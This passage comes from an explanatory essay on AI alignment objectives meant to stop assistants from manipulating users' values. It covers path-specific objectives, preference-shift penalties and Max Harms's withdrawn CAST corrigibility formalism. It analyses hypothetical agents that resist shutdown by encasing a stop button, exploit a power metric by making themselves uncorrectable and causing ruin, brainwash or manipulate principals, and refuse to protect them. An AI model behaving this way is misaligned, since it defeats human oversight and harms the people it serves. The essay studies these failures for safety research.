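Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Political beliefs are an example, because few people would trust an engineer to write down which beliefs users ought to hold. The method doesn't try to keep beliefs constant. It tries to ensure that the agent has nothing to gain by controlling them. For Alice's assistant it would work as follows:

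1. Choose the causal path to exclude. The designer marks Alice's values as delicate and, in the model used for scoring, removes every arrow through which the assistant's action could reach them, either directly or through her surroundings.
2. Simulate her values along a reference course. The model forecasts how they would develop from now on if the assistant took some default action, such as doing nothing.
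3. Let the assistant's action reach the outcome by the remaining paths. If it buys groceries, the fridge in the model fills up, and a simulated Alice with the values from step 2 chooses what to eat.
4. Score the resulting outcome, do the same for the other actions the assistant could take, and pick the best.

Farquhar and colleagues write the score as $\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$. This is the total reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ later, while the delicate variables $Z$ take the values they would have had under the default action $\bar a$. They prove that an agent trained on this score has no instrumental control incentive over $Z$, meaning it couldn't score higher by setting $Z$ separately. The proof uses only the graph, where no path runs from the action through $Z$ to the reward.

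They first test the method on an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10. The designers could add a penalty for pushing, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can specify the right penalty. An agent trained on the path-specific score is scored as if the person stayed where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route.

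Farquhar and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, and on the riverbank it mostly is. When they tried an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then used the clear path. With values, this flexibility means each forecast starts from the person's current values, including any changes the agent has already caused. An assistant that accidentally shifted Alice's tastes in March, though it had no incentive to, would start from the shifted tastes in April and wouldn't try to undo the change.

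Carroll and colleagues list the path-specific method among those similar to their natural-shifts reward, but the two give different results for Charlie. In the path-specific model, he keeps aiming for two units and drinking one however much the assistant frightens him, so the assistant gains nothing by frightening him. The natural-shifts agent does gain, because it counts the water he actually drinks. For Derek, the methods agree. Motivating him leads to poetry, which scores well by his simulated values, so the path-specific agent pushes him into that life even though he will hate it.

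### When values move anyway

Removing an agent's incentive to change something doesn't stop the agent from changing it. Farquhar and colleagues say this and demonstrate it in their second experiment. They reused Krueger and colleagues' toy news site, where readers grow more interested in whatever they see. They treated readers' interests as delicate and selected among recommenders by predicted clicks from readers whose interests had followed a reference course.

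Readers' interests then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Their loyalty to the site, which the researchers had not marked as delicate, changed about as much as before. This is what the method should do, but interests still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the topic they already like, and it would do this even with no incentive to change what they like next.

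Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to move recommenders between groups of readers so that none would benefit from the changes it caused. This slowed learning at first, which slowed the drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger.

The app can fail Alice in the same way if we change the earlier numbers so that she clicks burger posts with probability 0.7 from the start. Based on her unchanged tastes, the predicted total is 2.1 clicks for three burger posts and 1.8 for three salad posts. The recommender therefore shows her burgers, and her tastes shift exactly as they would have under the ordinary score. If every available post would change her tastes somehow, no scoring method could keep them from changing.

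Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called stability, which requires that side effects on the delicate part of the world be unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right places, but you can fumble with it or even use it as a mallet without opening it. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already live among many influences pulling in different directions. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that most of the effect of one persuasive conversation later faded gives this some support. But a person who uses an assistant every day may be persuaded again before the last effect has worn off. Farquhar and colleagues concede that they know no way to prove a system stable. They also give an example of an unstable system, in which the content that best fits a user's current outlook happens to radicalise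 them.

Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive more broadly for this reason. Under their definition, an objective creates one if every policy that scores best on it changes how the person's values develop, compared with the do-nothing policy. The path-specific score therefore gives Derek's assistant an influence incentive, even though the assistant has no instrumental reason to change his values. Farquhar and colleagues' definition is more useful for asking what an agent is trying to do, and Carroll and colleagues' for asking what will happen to Derek.

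Scoring an agent by values it cannot move removes a reason to manipulate people, but it also removes a reason to avoid damaging their values. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait pleases the user more at the time but leaves them disillusioned, so they enjoy later recommendations less. A recommender scored by the user's values at each step takes this loss into account and shows news until the last step, when there are no later recommendations to affect. The natural-shifts agent always shows clickbait, because it scores every item by the values of a user who has seen only ordinary news and never becomes disillusioned.

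Freezing values in the model can also leave the incentive to change them intact. Suppose burger posts give Alice a taste for burgers and also teach her which restaurants deliver late. The designer freezes her tastes but not her knowledge, because informing her is part of the app's job. In the data, people who saw burger posts acquired both the taste and the knowledge, and people who saw salad posts acquired neither, so training can't determine which of the two made people click more burger posts later. The method works as intended if the trained model attributes those clicks to taste. If it attributes them to knowledge instead, freezing taste changes none of its predictions, and the app keeps pushing burgers as much as it would have without the freeze.

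More data of the same sort wouldn't settle this. The useful data would come from people who know every burger restaurant in town but don't care for burgers, such as delivery riders. But a recommender that plans for everybody based on data from delivery riders could behave strangely. Farquhar and colleagues relate their stability condition to a similar earlier warning that an agent may systematically influence a variable that carries information about its reward, even if it has no incentive to control that variable.

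### Modelling what would have happened

All of these methods except scoring by initial or current values need a forecast of how a person would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to make one. The most principled is to choose a reference policy that the designer trusts and simulate the person's values under it. If that is too hard, the designer can write down a rule for how such values usually drift, or hold them at their present level and hope they wouldn't have moved much. In the news-site experiment, the simulated policy did slightly better than the two shortcuts, though all three reduced drift by similar amounts. This is mildly encouraging, but the simulation was unlikely to be wrong because the researchers knew the toy site's exact rules.

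To score a salad, the path-specific method treats tonight's dinner as the salad when the model predicts what is left in the fridge tomorrow, and as the default dinner when it predicts what happens to Alice's tastes. Outside a simulation, this combined forecast can't be tested directly, because nobody can serve Alice both dinners at once and observe the result. Farquhar and colleagues show that, for effects spanning more than one step, no experiment can measure the quantity their score requires unless the designer adds assumptions about how the two hypothetical courses of events relate. Such assumptions are easy to justify in a simulator but hard to justify for a person.

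The forecast also needs data about people's values, which nobody can observe directly. Those people have usually been using the system already, so it may have changed their values. Errors in the forecast are also hard to discover. If the model wrongly predicts that Alice would have given up her diet, the assistant starts ordering burgers, and nothing that happens later reveals that she would still be eating salads without the assistant.

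Someone then has to choose the reference course. In their 2022 recommender experiment, Carroll and colleagues would ideally have used the way tastes develop in someone who can see all the content and choose freely from it. No such person exists, so they used a recommender that picks at random. With it, their simulated users' tastes drifted in the opposite direction from where the engagement-driven recommenders pushed them. But random recommendations still influence people, as the news site showed, so they are only a rough substitute for having no recommender.

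### Penalties and constraints

If removing the incentive leaves side effects, a designer can make the agent pay for changing people's values, whatever the reason for the change. Carroll and colleagues did this in the same experiment. Let $\hat r_t(u)$ be the worth of the item the user picks at step $t$, judged by preferences $u$. They measured the shift caused by a recommender $\pi$ as

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) - \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\right],$$

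where $u_t^{\pi}$ stands for the preferences users have with the recommender and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ for preferences the designer trusts. The sum is large if people enjoy what they are shown only because their tastes have changed. The researchers used two sets of trusted preferences, the initial ones $u_0$ and those under random recommendations, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. The penalised recommender maximises engagement minus a multiple of each shift, which after rescaling comes to

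$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi})\right] + \nu_1\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_0)\right] + \nu_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right],$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty. In the experiment all three terms had equal weight. The table gives the results for recommenders trained to maximise the long-run total. The researchers trained the one in the last column without access to the simulated users, using only a model of them learned from their past choices.

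| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty, trained on learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users held at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 4.43 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 | 15.52 |

The penalised recommenders learned to maximise the sum, so its rise is weaker evidence for the method than the fact that users' preferences visibly stayed closer to both trusted courses. The last column is also encouraging, since a company would have to work from a learned model too. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, which the researchers describe as slight. A company might disagree, although part of the 7.49 came from tastes that the recommender had itself produced.

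An agent can still gain by changing people if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. On the illustrative numbers used earlier, Derek's life as a poet scores −10 by his values at the time, +10 by his initial values and +10 by his natural ones. With equal weights, the total is +10 per step, compared with 0 for leaving him alone, so the penalised agent still pushes him into poetry. The penalty rises when people like an outcome more than their old selves would have and falls when they like it less, so it can even become a bonus. It was designed to catch recommenders that make users easier to please, and it misses an agent that makes someone miserable.

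Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper replaces the penalty with a strict rule. The agent maximises satisfaction by the person's values at the time, but may use only policies under which those values develop exactly as they would have without it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_0).$$

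This constraint rules out side effects as well as deliberate influence, and it protects people. Derek's assistant leaves him alone, Charlie's stops frightening him, and the recommender shows ordinary news. But a policy of doing nothing always satisfies the constraint, and often few other policies do. In all five examples that Carroll and colleagues compare, the best permitted policy is to take the default action every time.

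Alice's assistant would find it hard to do anything useful under this rule, because her chance of returning to burgers by June must stay at exactly 0.7. A good salad recipe might lower it to 0.69, so the assistant must either withhold the recipe or send it with something that weakens her resolve by the same amount. The rule is meant to prevent manipulation, but it permits the second option as well as the first. Allowing small departures from 0.7 would let the assistant send the recipe alone, but someone would have to decide how small, and many small departures can add up.

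Some systems are meant to influence their users. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, whose AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when she is tired, but is glad of them once they have got her exercising. The constrained trainer never nudges her. Carroll and colleagues think this is more or less acceptable, since a trainer that overrides a tired person's wishes may be paternalistic. Many people who pay for a personal trainer would disagree. The designer can't fix the formula by adding an exception for Diana, because her example has the same states, actions and rewards as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Any rule based only on those will treat the trainer and the conspiracy feed alike.

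## Measuring power over a fixed range of possible values

Baselines that use a person's initial, natural or simulated values all score an agent by how well things turn out according to some version of what the person wants. Max Harms proposed instead scoring the agent by how much difference the person's actions make, across a wide range of things the person might want. He published the mathematics in June 2024 and withdrew it in November 2025, after finding that it rewards an agent for ruining the world.

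### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms has worked on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2017, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In his project, CAST (Corrigibility As Singular Target), he argues that developers should make corrigibility an agent's only goal. *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) describes corrigibility as one simple property that produces obedience, caution, transparency and a willingness to shut down. A corrigible agent tries to help its principal find and fix the agent's own flaws.

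Corrigibility has to be the agent's only goal because any other goal can give it a reason to resist correction. Suppose an agent earns one point for every paperclip it makes, but if its stop button is pressed, it instead earns 100 points for shutting down. The agent does best by encasing the button in concrete if paperclips are easy to make, and by pressing the button itself if they are hard to make. A corrigible agent would make paperclips only because its principal had asked for them, so it would have no reason to continue once the principal asked for something else.

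Harms doesn't claim that this would make AI safe. He warns that a corrigible system is extremely open to misuse because it obeys whoever its principal is. He would rather the world stopped building more capable systems for now. He offered his formal measure as a starting point for other researchers.

He thought the hardest part of defining corrigibility was ruling out manipulation. Since manipulating people seems close to the opposite of empowering them, he began by trying to define power.

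### Local power, term by term

Harms uses the four variables from the example of Alice's diet: environment, values, actions and outcome. He assumes that no environment rules out any value function, and that no value function rules out any action. This lets him compare Alice with an otherwise identical Alice who wants something else.

Harms's first idea was to compare what happens when Alice acts with what happens when she does nothing. That comparison would include a case he didn't want to call power, in which an AI watches her face and, as soon as she does anything at all, gives her whatever her face shows she wants. Acting is then far better for her than doing nothing, even though it makes no difference which action she takes.

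His final definition compares two ways of choosing her action. For an environment $x$ and a value function $v$, her local power is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\substack{v' \sim Q,\; a \sim P(A \mid x, v)\\ d \sim P(D \mid x, v', a)}}\big[v(d)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\substack{v' \sim Q,\; a' \sim P(A \mid x, v')\\ d' \sim P(D \mid x, v', a')}}\big[v(d')\big].$$

$P$ is the agent's model of how the world works, and $Q$ is a fixed distribution over possible value functions. $A$ and $D$ stand for her action and the outcome. If $v$ is a liking for pizza, the calculation goes like this:

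1. Draw another value function $v'$ from $Q$, say a liking for cake.
2. For the first term, let Alice order as a pizza lover would, while her face and everything else about her reflect a liking for cake. Score the dinner that results by $v$, the pizza lover's values.
3. For the second term, let her order as a cake lover would, with a face to match. Score that dinner by $v$ as well.
4. Average each term over all the possible draws, then subtract the second from the first.

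The two terms differ only in which values determine Alice's order. Local power is therefore how much better the outcome is, by the pizza lover's values, when Alice acts on those values rather than random ones. Harms thinks of the first term as testing whether the world would still look good if Alice had placed the right order by mistake.

The environment stays fixed throughout, which matters when the agent can alter values. Suppose an AI picks a random number and uses it to decide both what to cook and what to make Alice want. If we didn't know the number, we could infer from her wanting pizza that the AI would cook pizza, and she would seem to be getting her wish. Once we fix the number, dinner is the same whatever she wants, so her local power is 0.

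### Queen Alice's dinner

In Harms's worked example, Alice is a queen with many servants. She values pizza at +80, cake at +10 and broccoli at −50, on a scale from −100 to 100. $Q$ assigns each food a whole number on that scale, with every number equally likely. Alice orders her favourite food with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.05.

Her servants are unreliable. They bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time, and they take no notice of her face. The chance that pizza arrives is therefore $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.645$, which leaves 0.1775 for each of the others. The first term is

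$$0.645 \times 80 + 0.1775 \times 10 + 0.1775 \times (-50) = 44.5.$$

In the second term, she orders according to randomly drawn values, so each food is equally likely to arrive. The three foods are worth 13.3 to her on average, and her local power is about 31.

| Servants | First term | Second term | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
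| Read her wishes and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

Harms gives 56 for the obedient servants, though the figure is closer to 57. The servants who read her wishes would bring her pizza every night, the best of the three dinners, worth 80 to her. They still leave her with no power, because she would get pizza even if she ordered broccoli.

Harms ranks having power above getting what one wants because servants who judge what someone wants from her face can guess wrong. A system that is sure it knows what Alice wants may keep going when she tells it to stop, and he wouldn't call that system corrigible. Some readers will think this ranking is backwards, because most people care more about getting the dinner they want than about having ordered it.

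Under this measure, an agent also gains nothing by steering Alice's actions without changing her values. If pizza is the easiest food to provide, for example, the agent might somehow make her order pizza whatever she wants. Her order is then the same in both terms, so her local power is 0.

### Why the possible values come from a fixed distribution

Harms explains why $v'$ should not be drawn from the agent's beliefs about what Alice values, although that would seem more natural. If the agent were certain that she wanted pizza, $v'$ would always be a liking for pizza, the two terms would be identical, and her measured power would be zero however well her servants obeyed her. Her measured power would then increase as her values became harder to predict.

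In a smaller example, Alice wants either pizza or salad, values her favourite at 1 and the other at 0, and has servants who obey her perfectly. If $p$ is the probability that she wants pizza, her average local power is $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.18 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5. The agent could therefore nearly triple her measured power by changing her tastes so that she is equally likely to want either dish, even though her servants would obey her exactly as before. If her power were negative, the agent would gain by making her values more predictable instead.

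Harms removes this reward by choosing $Q$ in advance, so that nothing the agent does to Alice can change it. In the dinner example, $Q$ gives every value function equal weight. Equal weighting doesn't work in general, because there are infinitely many possible value functions, so he gives simpler ones more weight. He also puts them all on the same bounded scale, so that no set of values dominates just because its numbers are larger.

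He calls the preference for simplicity somewhat arbitrary, but it matters because $Q$ determines which orders the agent prepares to obey. Real people's values are complicated, so they may get very little weight compared with a simple wish such as having as much pizza as possible.

### From power to empowerment

Local power concerns one value function at a time. To get Alice's power in an environment, Harms averages over all of them:

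$$\text{power}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim Q}\big[\text{localPower}(x, v)\big].$$

Both $v$ and $v'$ now come from $Q$, so Alice's strong preference for pizza no longer affects the calculation. Harms doesn't give a figure for her household, but his assumptions imply a power of about 23.5 with the unreliable servants and 42.7 with the obedient ones.

Empowerment is the increase in expected power that an agent's policy $\pi$ produces, compared with the do-nothing policy $\pi_0$:

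$$\text{empowerment}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(X \mid \pi)}\big[\text{power}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(X \mid \pi_0)}\big[\text{power}(x')\big].$$

An agent that trains the unreliable servants until they always obey has therefore empowered Alice by about 19.2, if they would otherwise have stayed unreliable.

Harms points out that the agent has no reason to leave Alice's actual values alone, since they don't affect its score. Suppose a treatment stops Alice from ever placing the wrong order but also turns her into a broccoli lover. With obedient servants, the treatment raises the pizza lover's local power from 56.7 to 66.7, and it helps every other possible Alice in a similar way. The agent gives her the treatment because doing so raises its score, and the change in her tastes doesn't lower it. To discourage this, Harms multiplies empowerment by a similarity factor, which falls as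 her probable values depart from what they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

### Why the agent was supposed to obey

Harms tested the measure on a version of the stop-button problem in which the agent acts, the principal acts, and then the agent acts again. Even if the agent is almost certain that its principal wants it to shut down, it doesn't do so on its first move, because then it couldn't respond if the principal asked for something else. It uses that move to make it easier for the principal to give clear orders. If the principal then says "shut down", it does.

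This is more or less the behaviour Harms wanted. The agent waits for the order, even when it could guess what the order will be, and doesn't try to prevent it. He believed that the agent's last move would depend only on what the principal did, so the agent would do just as well if it couldn't see the principal's values.

Harms's one worry about the formula in 2024 was that an agent can raise measured power by making the world that suits one set of values worse by the standards of others. For example, it could bring a pizza lover her pizza and then burn down every salad bar in town. The pizza lover loses nothing, but a salad lover who got pizza by chance would now be much worse off, so the formula's second term falls. Harms wrote that he wasn't sure how worried to be about this.

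He also warned that making his measure central to any training process would be a grave mistake. A year later, Potham and Harms nevertheless listed a formal metric for corrigibility as a reinforcement learning reward among the methods they wanted researchers to try, and cited his 2024 work for it. Apparently nobody tried it, since Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Harms for 80,000 Hours on 19 October 2025, reports that there had been essentially no empirical work on CAST by then.

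### The minus sign

A month after that interview, Harms published *Serious Flaws in CAST* and added a note to *0. CAST* that his formalism had "failed catastrophically". The failure comes from the second term of local power, which the formula subtracts.

To see it, assume that Alice's order reveals exactly which values produced it, and that the agent can bring about any outcome it likes. Let $f(w, o)$ be the outcome the agent chooses when the rest of Alice's behaviour suggests values $w$ and her order expresses values $o$. Power then becomes

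$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim Q,\; v' \sim Q}\big[v(f(v', v)) - v(f(v', v'))\big].$$

In the subtracted term, the order always matches the rest of her behaviour. In the other term, the two usually differ, because they come from separate draws. An agent that can tell these cases apart scores highest by obeying when the order and behaviour differ and, when they match, bringing about an outcome that is very bad under as many value functions as possible. It loses nothing even when $v$ and $v'$ happen to be the same, because the two terms are then identical and cancel out.

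Harms had assumed that an agent would do worse by disobeying, since disobedience might reduce the first term as well as the second. He had not considered an agent that checks for a match first.

A toy example, not from Harms, shows how large the reward can be. Suppose $Q$ contains two equally likely value functions. Each assigns 1 to its own best outcome, 0 to the other's best outcome, and −1 to ruin. One agent always obeys Alice's order. The other obeys when the order conflicts with the rest of her behaviour, but causes ruin when the two agree.

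| Values drawn | Always obeys | Ruins everything on a match |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ and $v'$ are the same | $1 - 1 = 0$ | $-1 - (-1) = 0$ |
| $v$ and $v'$ differ | $1 - 0 = 1$ | $1 - (-1) = 2$ |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |

No agent can score higher than the one that ruins everything. The score is always 0 when the value functions are the same, and it can't exceed 2 when they differ.

In real life, people's orders nearly always match what they want, so this agent would almost always choose ruin. Obedience improves its score only in hypothetical cases where Alice wants one thing and orders another. Harms expects that such an agent would first make itself impossible to correct and then turn as much of the universe as it could into something beings with typical values would find horrible, possibly including torture. The similarity factor doesn't prevent this, because the agent can ruin everything Alice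 cares about without changing what she cares about.

The flaw arises only if the agent can detect Alice's values from something other than her orders. If the agent in the toy case could see only the order, it could not recognise a match, and its best policy would be to obey, which would score 0.5. Harms had included a direct path from values to outcomes so that servants would earn no credit for reading faces, but the same path lets the agent check for a match. Blocking that path would be hard in practice, because an assistant that has worked for Alice for a year knows much about her besides tonight's order.

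Harms found the error while working through a toy problem at another researcher's request. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at the institute had seriously checked the mathematics, and no researcher who read his work seemed to notice the problem. He now advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of any term meant to reflect human values, even hypothetical values.

### Two patches

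The simplest repair is to delete the subtracted term and maximise what remains:

$$\text{power}'(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\substack{v,\, v' \sim Q,\; a \sim P(A \mid x, v)\\ d \sim P(D \mid x, v', a)}}\big[v(d)\big].$$

Ruin now counts as a bad outcome. Alice's orders still matter, because they are the only part of her behaviour that comes from the values used for scoring.

Harms objects that unclear orders could lead the agent to gather power. Suppose Alice says "sort dinner out for me", which could come from thousands of different wishes. The agent then scores well by doing whatever suits most of the simple value functions in $Q$. If more money and control would help it satisfy most of them, it may accumulate both until she clarifies what she wants. It has a reason to help her speak clearly, but Harms still finds the incentive worrying, because an agent that gathers power while waiting for instructions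 isn't corrigible.

His other patch keeps the subtraction but adds a third draw from $Q$:

$$\text{power}^*(x) = \text{power}'(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\substack{v,\, v',\, v^* \sim Q,\; a' \sim P(A \mid x, v')\\ d' \sim P(D \mid x, v^*, a')}}\big[v(d')\big].$$

In the subtracted term, Alice's order now comes from $v'$ and the rest of her behaviour from $v^*$. A match is therefore no more likely in one term than in the other, and checking for one no longer helps the agent. In the toy case, both patches restore the right order:

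| Measure | Always obeys | Ruins everything on a match |
|---|---|---|
| Original power | 0.5 | 1 |
| Without the subtracted term | 1 | 0 |
| With a third draw | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Harms believes the third draw stops the agent from getting anything useful out of Alice's values. But he dislikes the added complexity and the remaining minus sign, and he doesn't think the result captures what power means.

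Harms is right to distrust the minus sign, as adding one outcome to the toy case shows. The outcome is worth 1 to the person who ordered it and −1 to the other possible person, like the pizza that comes with burnt-down salad bars. An agent that always delivers this version scores 1 under the second patch, twice the score of an agent that obeys without doing damage. The patch therefore fixes the flaw Harms published in 2025 but not the one he worried about in 2024.

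Harms concluded that it was best to discard the formalism and keep it only as a warning. He still considers corrigibility a more promising target than human values, because developers might recover from narrowly missing it.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

A measure of power doesn't have to subtract anyone's values. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count how many different goals a person could reach if they tried. A goal is a set of situations the person might want to bring about. If $p_g$ is the probability that they would succeed with goal $g$, their power, measured in bits, is

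$$\log_2 \sum_g p_g^{\,2}.$$

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses has none.

If the three possible dinners are the only goals, Queen Alice has about 0.3 bits of power with her unreliable servants and 1.3 with the obedient ones. She would have 1.6 if she also never ordered the wrong food. Ruining everybody's dinner lowers the total, since the total has no subtracted term that the agent could exploit. In this model, goals affect the world only through what people do, so the agent has no separate information about Alice's values to compare with her orders.

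In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a revised version of the measure from properties they think such a measure should have, including some that favour giving power to the people who have the least. They argue that an agent with this objective would follow orders and accept correction, but they leave most of the testing to a companion paper.

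In both versions, the agent forms no beliefs about what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham see this as an advantage, because people's goals change and are hard to infer from behaviour. It also means the agent can't raise its score merely by replacing one goal with another. But the agent gains by making people better at pursuing whatever goals they have, as Heitzig and Potham intend. It would therefore give Alice the treatment that stops her making mistakes when she orders, even if the treatment also made her love broccoli.

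## Penalising departures from what the principal would value if the agent did nothing

Harms added the similarity factor to stop the agent from giving Alice the broccoli treatment. The factor doesn't share the flaw in his measure of power, and a designer could combine it with a different measure of an agent's usefulness. But it has other faults, most of which Harms described when he proposed it. In the worst case, the agent scores highest by brainwashing Alice, because another AI would have brainwashed her if this one had done nothing.

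### Empowerment multiplied by similarity

Harms scores a policy $\pi$ by

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big).$$

The similarity is 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they stop overlapping. As an example of such a function he suggests $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

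$$D = \sum_v P(v \mid \pi)\, \ln \frac{P(v \mid \pi)}{P(v \mid \pi_0)}.$$

To calculate $D$, take each value function the principal might have and divide its probability under the agent's policy by its probability under the do-nothing policy. Then take the logarithm of each ratio and average them, giving more weight to the values she is more likely to have under the agent's policy. For Alice's return to burgers, which has probability 0.95 under her assistant's real policy and 0.7 under the do-nothing policy, this gives

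$$D = 0.95 \ln \frac{0.95}{0.7} + 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.3} \approx 0.20.$$

The similarity is therefore about 0.82, and the assistant loses 18% of whatever it would have scored for empowering her.

With this factor, the agent avoids the broccoli treatment, at least in a simple case. In Queen Alice's household, training the servants to obey produces an empowerment of about 19.2, and adding the treatment raises this to about 26.8. Suppose that if the agent did nothing, Alice would prefer pizza with probability 0.9 and broccoli with probability 0.1, and that the treatment swaps these probabilities. The similarity then falls to 0.17 and the score to about 4.6, so the agent scores much higher if it only trains the servants.

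Harms multiplied empowerment by similarity because he didn't know how to weigh one against the other. A designer who subtracted a penalty would have to decide how much change in a person's values to accept in exchange for 15 units of empowerment, and it isn't clear what the units are. With a product, both numbers have to be high. However, multiplying only moves the decision into the choice of similarity function. For example, $e^{-D/10}$ also equals 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 for very different ones, but it gives the treatment a similarity of 0.84 and a score of about 22.4, so the agent would turn Alice into a broccoli lover after all.

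Harms's earlier sketch, for the stop-button problem, deducted a flat 200 points for manipulation. He abandoned it because almost any action has a tiny chance of changing somebody's values, and so could lose all 200 points. Under the product formula, a salad recipe that lowers Alice's chance of returning to burgers from 0.7 to 0.69 reduces the assistant's score by only about 0.02%, whereas the strict rule that Carroll and colleagues considered would forbid the recipe. Doing nothing scores 0, so the assistant also has a reason to help her.

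Multiplying by similarity causes a problem when empowerment is negative. If a policy reduces Alice's power by 10, a similarity of 1 gives a score of −10 and a similarity of 0.3 gives −3, so changing her values improves the score. An agent scored once on its whole policy can avoid a negative score by doing nothing. But Harms's version for longer periods averages the score over many moments, so an agent might accept negative empowerment on one day to get higher scores on others, and on that day it would gain by changing what she wants.

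The factor can also miss changes that cancel out, because it compares overall probabilities. Suppose Alice will want burgers in June if an old friend visits and salads if he doesn't, and the chance of a visit is 0.5. If an assistant persuades her to want salads when he visits and burgers when he doesn't, it changes what she wants in both cases. But her overall chance of wanting burgers is still 0.5, so the similarity is 1.

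Unlike Harms's measure of power, the similarity depends on Alice's actual values, because the factor is meant to protect them. One reader told Harms that this was a let-down, because corrigibility was supposed to let designers avoid having to understand human values. Harms admitted that the machine would need at least a rough understanding of those values to avoid disrupting them. He thinks this is different from designers needing that understanding in advance. That is fair, but the machine could misunderstand Alice's values and protect ones she doesn't have.

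### Teaching and unlearning

Harms's main complaint was that the factor counts every change in a person's values against the agent, including changes the person would welcome on reflection. Even talking about the history of philosophy could lower the score. He wrote that he knew of no better formula.

In Alice's case, the assistant loses more by helping her than by undermining her. If it helps her eat well, as she originally asked, and her chance of wanting burgers in June falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the similarity is 0.71. When it instead made her almost certain to give up her diet, the similarity was 0.82. Helping her is penalised more because it changes her preferences more, and the factor measures only the size of the change.

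Small shifts in values bring only small penalties, as the salad recipe showed, so the agent could still hold most ordinary conversations. A temporary shift like the one in *Deflecting the Value Compass* might add very little to an assistant's penalty. The penalty becomes serious when the agent teaches well, because good teaching can change what a student cares about for life. This score would therefore give the agent a reason to teach less well.

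Harms saw a worse possibility, in which the agent brainwashes its principal into unlearning whatever it has taught her. Suppose Alice orders a course in moral philosophy, and it raises the probability that she cares deeply about animals from 0.1 to 0.6. The similarity falls to 0.47. If the agent can then reverse the change without greatly reducing her power, the similarity returns to 1 and the agent's score more than doubles. The agent gains by giving her the course, because obeying her orders is how it empowers her, and gains again by undoing the course's effect.

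If the assistant had accidentally made Alice indifferent to other people, most of us would want it to try to repair the damage. The factor rewards that repair, but for the same reason it also rewards reversing the change made by the philosophy course, whatever Alice herself thinks of either change. An assistant trained with Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific method would not try to reverse either one.

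### Protecting the principal from other people

The same reader raised a problem with outside influences. Suppose Alice would have gone back to burgers because of a burger chain's advertising. The adverts appear whether or not her assistant acts, so their effect is part of the baseline. If the assistant blocks them and her chance of wanting burgers falls to 0.3, the similarity is again 0.71, so protecting her lowers the assistant's score by 29%.

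Harms agreed that the factor stops an agent from meaningfully defending its principal against manipulation. He added that the agent couldn't even let her use general tools it had provided, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. He thought that, at the extreme, it might manipulate her on behalf of the people who would otherwise have influenced her.

The reader suspected that the agent would refuse to defend its principal even if she asked. The formula makes this likely but not certain, because ignoring an order reduces her power. If Alice tells the assistant to block the adverts, it would lose 29% through similarity by obeying and some empowerment by ignoring her. It refuses unless ignoring such orders would reduce her empowerment by more than 29%, which seems unlikely for one request among thousands. If she doesn't ask, the assistant has no reason to protect her, because her measured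 power doesn't fall when an advertiser changes her tastes. She can still get whatever she orders.

This objection seems more damaging than the one about teaching. A designer might accept an assistant that teaches badly if it left people's values alone. But an assistant that refuses to block manipulators, or even manipulates people in their place, fails at the factor's only purpose.

### True information

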